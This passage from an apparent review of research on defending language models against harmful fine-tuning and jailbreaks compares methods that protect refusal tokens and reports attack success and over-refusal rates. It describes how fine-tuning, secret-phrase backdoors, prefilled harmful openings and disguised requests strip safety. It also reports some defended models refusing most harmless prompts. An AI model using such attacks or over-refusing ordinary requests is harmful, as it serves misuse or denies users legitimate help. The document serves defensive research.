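| Harmful answers | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
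| Examples of an absolutely obedient assistant | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Harmful answers after a secret phrase | 90.9% | 80.5% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| Samsum summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| GSM8K mathematics problems | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

Qi and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the constraint. This holds for the harmful answers, where warm-up alone had no effect, but not for Samsum, where warm-up accounted for nearly all of the improvement. When training starts, $\rho_t$ is 1 and the multiplier is 1 whatever $\beta_t$ is, so the constraint can't make the first step smaller. Most of the damage from Samsum came within ten steps.

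The constraint can also make fine-tuning less effective. Llama 2 solved 25.5% of the GSM8K problems before fine-tuning, 41.7% after standard fine-tuning, and 37.4% with the constraint and warm-up, so it lost about a quarter of the gain. With warm-up alone, it solved 41.6%, so a company that trains only on ordinary data might do best with warm-up and no constraint. On Gemma, the constraint didn't reduce the GSM8K score, and after training on harmful answers, it cut the rate of harmful responses from 81.6% to 1.9%.

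Applying the strong setting to every token kept Llama 2's harmful responses to 0.5% after training on harmful answers, but cut its GSM8K accuracy to 2.1%. Applying the weak setting to every token preserved most of the accuracy but left 86.2% of responses harmful. A uniform setting of 0.5 gave 7.2% harmful responses and 34.8% accuracy, which was closer to the results of concentrating the constraint on the opening tokens but still worse on both measures.

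A provider that runs the fine-tuning can impose this loss on its customers. Someone who downloads the model can simply use the ordinary one.

### Protecting particular tokens at any position

A cruder way to protect the opening tokens is to exclude them from the fine-tuning loss. In *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for the first five tokens of every response. The resulting model was safer than after standard fine-tuning but less useful, since a model also learns from those tokens how to begin the task. Its predictions for some later tokens, such as the seventh, also shifted towards those of a deliberately unsafe model. Li and colleagues therefore score every token in the data by how much more probable it is under an unsafe model than under one trained for the task, and exclude the highest-scoring tokens.

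*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi et al., 2026) selects tokens by their identity. It compared aligned and base versions of Qwen2.5 on responses to harmful questions and picked the 50 tokens whose probability rose most with alignment. The top ten include "I", "cannot" and "assistant", but also "or" and a comma. Adding 5 to the logits of all 50 at every step cut attack success from 33.5% to 0.5%. Blocking them instead raised it only to 41.5%, so the model could usually avoid complying without them.

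During fine-tuning, the method penalises changes in the probabilities of such tokens throughout the response and leaves other tokens largely unconstrained. With up to 10% harmful training data, attack success stayed between 5.75% and 9.27% on StrongREJECT and between 13.5% and 29.5% on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. A refusal at token 200 uses many of the same words as one at the start, so this approach might also preserve a mid-response refusal that a model has already learned, which a constraint on the first five tokens can't be relied on to do.

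### Choosing the first token during generation

A provider can also protect the opening without any training. In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) collect a model's refusals and count how often each token comes first. They then sample the first token of every response from those frequencies, whether the request is harmful or harmless. The token is nearly always "I", which opened every refusal they collected from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and more than 85% of those from Llama 2.

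Forcing "I" as the first token works because the model can still either comply or refuse. After a harmless request it can continue with "I'd be happy to help", while after a harmful one it is likely to refuse. Suppose an attack leaves a model with a 5% chance of opening with "I" and a 95% chance of opening with "Sure", and that the model refuses 90% of the time after "I" and never after "Sure". Without forcing, it refuses 4.5% of the time. With "I" forced, it refuses 90% of the time. If the attack also disguises the request, so that the model refuses only half the time after "I", forcing the token raises the refusal rate only to 50%.

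On Vicuna-7B, an older open model, the success rate of optimised strings fell from 98% to 0%. But an attack that hides the request inside another scenario still succeeded 46% of the time on Vicuna, 38% on Qwen2.5 and 40% on Gemma 2, down from 78–100%. These rates depend on searching for refusal phrases, although two people checked 50 responses per model that the search had labelled harmless and found no harmful continuations.

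The method slowed Llama 2 by only 2%, but Gemma 2's over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 12.0% to 20.8%. The forced word also interferes with responses that have to follow a strict format. Qwen2.5's score on HumanEval, a test of writing code, fell from 72.0% to 63.4%, even after software removed the introductory sentence. Its mathematics score didn't change.

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* protects the opening tokens from random sampling rather than from attacks. Services may raise the temperature to get more varied text, which sometimes turns a refusal into an answer. At a temperature of 2, between 14.5% and 38.2% of normally refused requests got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten tries, depending on the model.

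The remedy is to have the model first generate a trial response, always taking the most probable token. After each token, software checks whether the text could still be the start of a known refusal. Once the text no longer matches any known refusal, the software discards the trial and samples a response at the high temperature as usual. If the trial keeps matching, the user gets that refusal. Most trials for answerable requests end within a few tokens, so the typical delay rose by only 2.2% to 4.3%.

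The method raised the average share of refusals that survived from 91.9% to 98.3%. The share of requests with at least one non-refusal in ten tries fell to between 1.5% and 11.9%. The check misses late refusals because their openings match no refusal phrase, but these were only 4.3% of the refusals it missed. The method preserves mistaken refusals as much as justified ones, and it gives no protection when the model's most probable response is harmful.

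### A written decision before the reply

A refusal phrase is an indirect sign of a decision. *ShallowDefend*, from October 2026, makes the decision explicit. Before replying, the model assesses the user's intent in one line and states whether it will comply or refuse in another. The method targets attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages, so the model makes a new decision at each turn.

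Training uses reinforcement learning on conversations whose origin, harmful or harmless, is already known. A response scores 1 if its decision in the last turn matches that origin and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise. Without the reply requirement, the model could score well on harmful conversations by writing "refuse" and stopping. Another version adds a third option, a safe redirection, and has a separate model judge the reply.

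The table gives results for the version that checks only the decision. The safety column averages five sets of multi-turn attacks, including the human-written ones in the next column. XSB, like XSTest, measures over-refusal.

| Model | Safe replies, average | Safe replies, human-written attacks | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
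| With instructions to decide first | 66.3% | 44.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
| After training | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| With instructions to decide first | 71.8% | 46.9% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
| After training | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

Both trained models refused more than half of XSB's harmless prompts, although the paper describes the loss of helpfulness as modest. The strongest competing method on Llama similarly refused 50.3% of those prompts, and its rate of safe replies was 86.3%.

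The written decision seems to matter more than the assessment. Removing the decision line did more damage than any other change tested, and much more than removing the assessment. Forcing the decision to "refuse" made even the untrained models always reply safely. When the decision was forced to "comply", the untrained models usually gave harmful replies, but the trained ones stayed much safer, so training had also changed the reply itself.

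The researchers then forced a "refuse" decision and followed it with the opening of a harmful reply. A few harmful tokens removed most of the untrained models' protection. The trained Llama lost its protection gradually, but the trained Qwen3 did little better than the untrained one when the harmful opening was longer. The paper's threat model excludes anyone who can write the model's response, but the result still shows that an explicit decision to refuse doesn't reliably make a model recover from a harmful opening.

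### When the model opens with a refusal and then helps

Protecting the opening tokens assumes that a model that starts to refuse will keep refusing. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found that this assumption can fail after harmful fine-tuning. Tian, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 code model on 300 harmful cybersecurity examples and tested it on 110 harmful requests. The model still had at least a 30% chance of opening with a refusal on every request, but in 83 cases it began by refusing and then gave harmful content. This happened 22 times even among the 32 requests with a refusal probability above 90%.

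In Qi and colleagues' tests of base models, by contrast, a few words of refusal were enough to make most responses safe. Fine-tuning can evidently teach a model to refuse and then answer anyway. A defence that checks only the first few tokens would miss this.

Tian and colleagues' defence, published in November 2026, therefore protects the complete refusal. The provider keeps eight harmful prompts and one fixed refusal, and at every training step minimises

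$$L_{\text{user}} + 0.6\, L_{\text{anchor}} + L_{\text{path}}$$

Here $L_{\text{user}}$ is the ordinary loss on the customer's data. $L_{\text{anchor}}$ is the KL divergence of the current model from the original at the first response token, averaged over the eight prompts. $L_{\text{path}}$ is the supervised loss on every token of the fixed refusal, which Tian and colleagues call refusal-path reinforcement.

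They fine-tuned five models on 300 general harmful examples and tested them on three sets of requests for malicious code. The table gives average attack success rates.

| Training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None (original models) | 52.0% |
| Harmful data, no defence | 95.1% |
| With the anchor only | 71.9% |
| With the anchor and the refusal's first token | 61.7% |
| With the complete refusal only | 43.3% |
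| With the anchor and the complete refusal | 23.1% |

Training on the rest of the refusal cut attack success from 61.7% to 23.1%. The defended models were also safer than the originals, so the method adds new safety training as well as preserving the old.

The exact figures are less certain, because each ablation used a single training seed and the results varied erratically as the settings changed. With only the anchor, Llama 3.1's average attack success was 76.7% at a weight of 0.6, 47.2% at 1.5 and 92.4% at 3. Over-refusal on XSTest averaged 2.7% with the full defence and 59.0% with no defence. It isn't clear why models trained only to comply would refuse so many harmless prompts, so the comparison needs some caution.

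### Harm that appears later

Most of these methods preserve or strengthen a choice the model makes early in its answer. If the danger isn't apparent by then, they may preserve an opening that complies with the request. In the coding attack that decoupled refusal training addressed, for example, the harmful request becomes readable only as the model completes a program, so keeping the original model's first five tokens would preserve its tendency to start answering. *ShallowDefend* allows a new decision when the user sends another message, but not halfway through a reply.

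Refusal-path reinforcement doesn't solve this problem either. It trains the model to continue a refusal it has already begun, whereas recovery requires starting a refusal after harmful text. The two kinds of training could complement each other. Gu and colleagues suggest combining their forced first token with deeper safeguards, since the two work at different points in a response.

Qi and colleagues found no consistent improvement when they used the constraint and warm-up to fine-tune the Llama 2 model that had already had recovery training. After training on harmful answers, 5.2% of its responses were harmful, compared with 4.6% for the model without recovery training. The combination did better on the obedient-assistant data (3.0% against 8.1%) and on Samsum (1.2% against 3.2%), but slightly worse on the secret phrase (12.7% against 10.9%).

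These tests left little room for further improvement, because the constraint alone kept most responses safe. They also didn't measure whether the model could still recover from a harmful start after fine-tuning. The constraint is very weak beyond the fifth token, so fine-tuning could erase that ability while leaving the opening refusals intact. A better test would give the fine-tuned models harmful starts of different lengths. Tian and colleagues' method could also be extended by placing harmful text before some of the fixed refusals, so that each training step taught the model both to recover and to open with a refusal.
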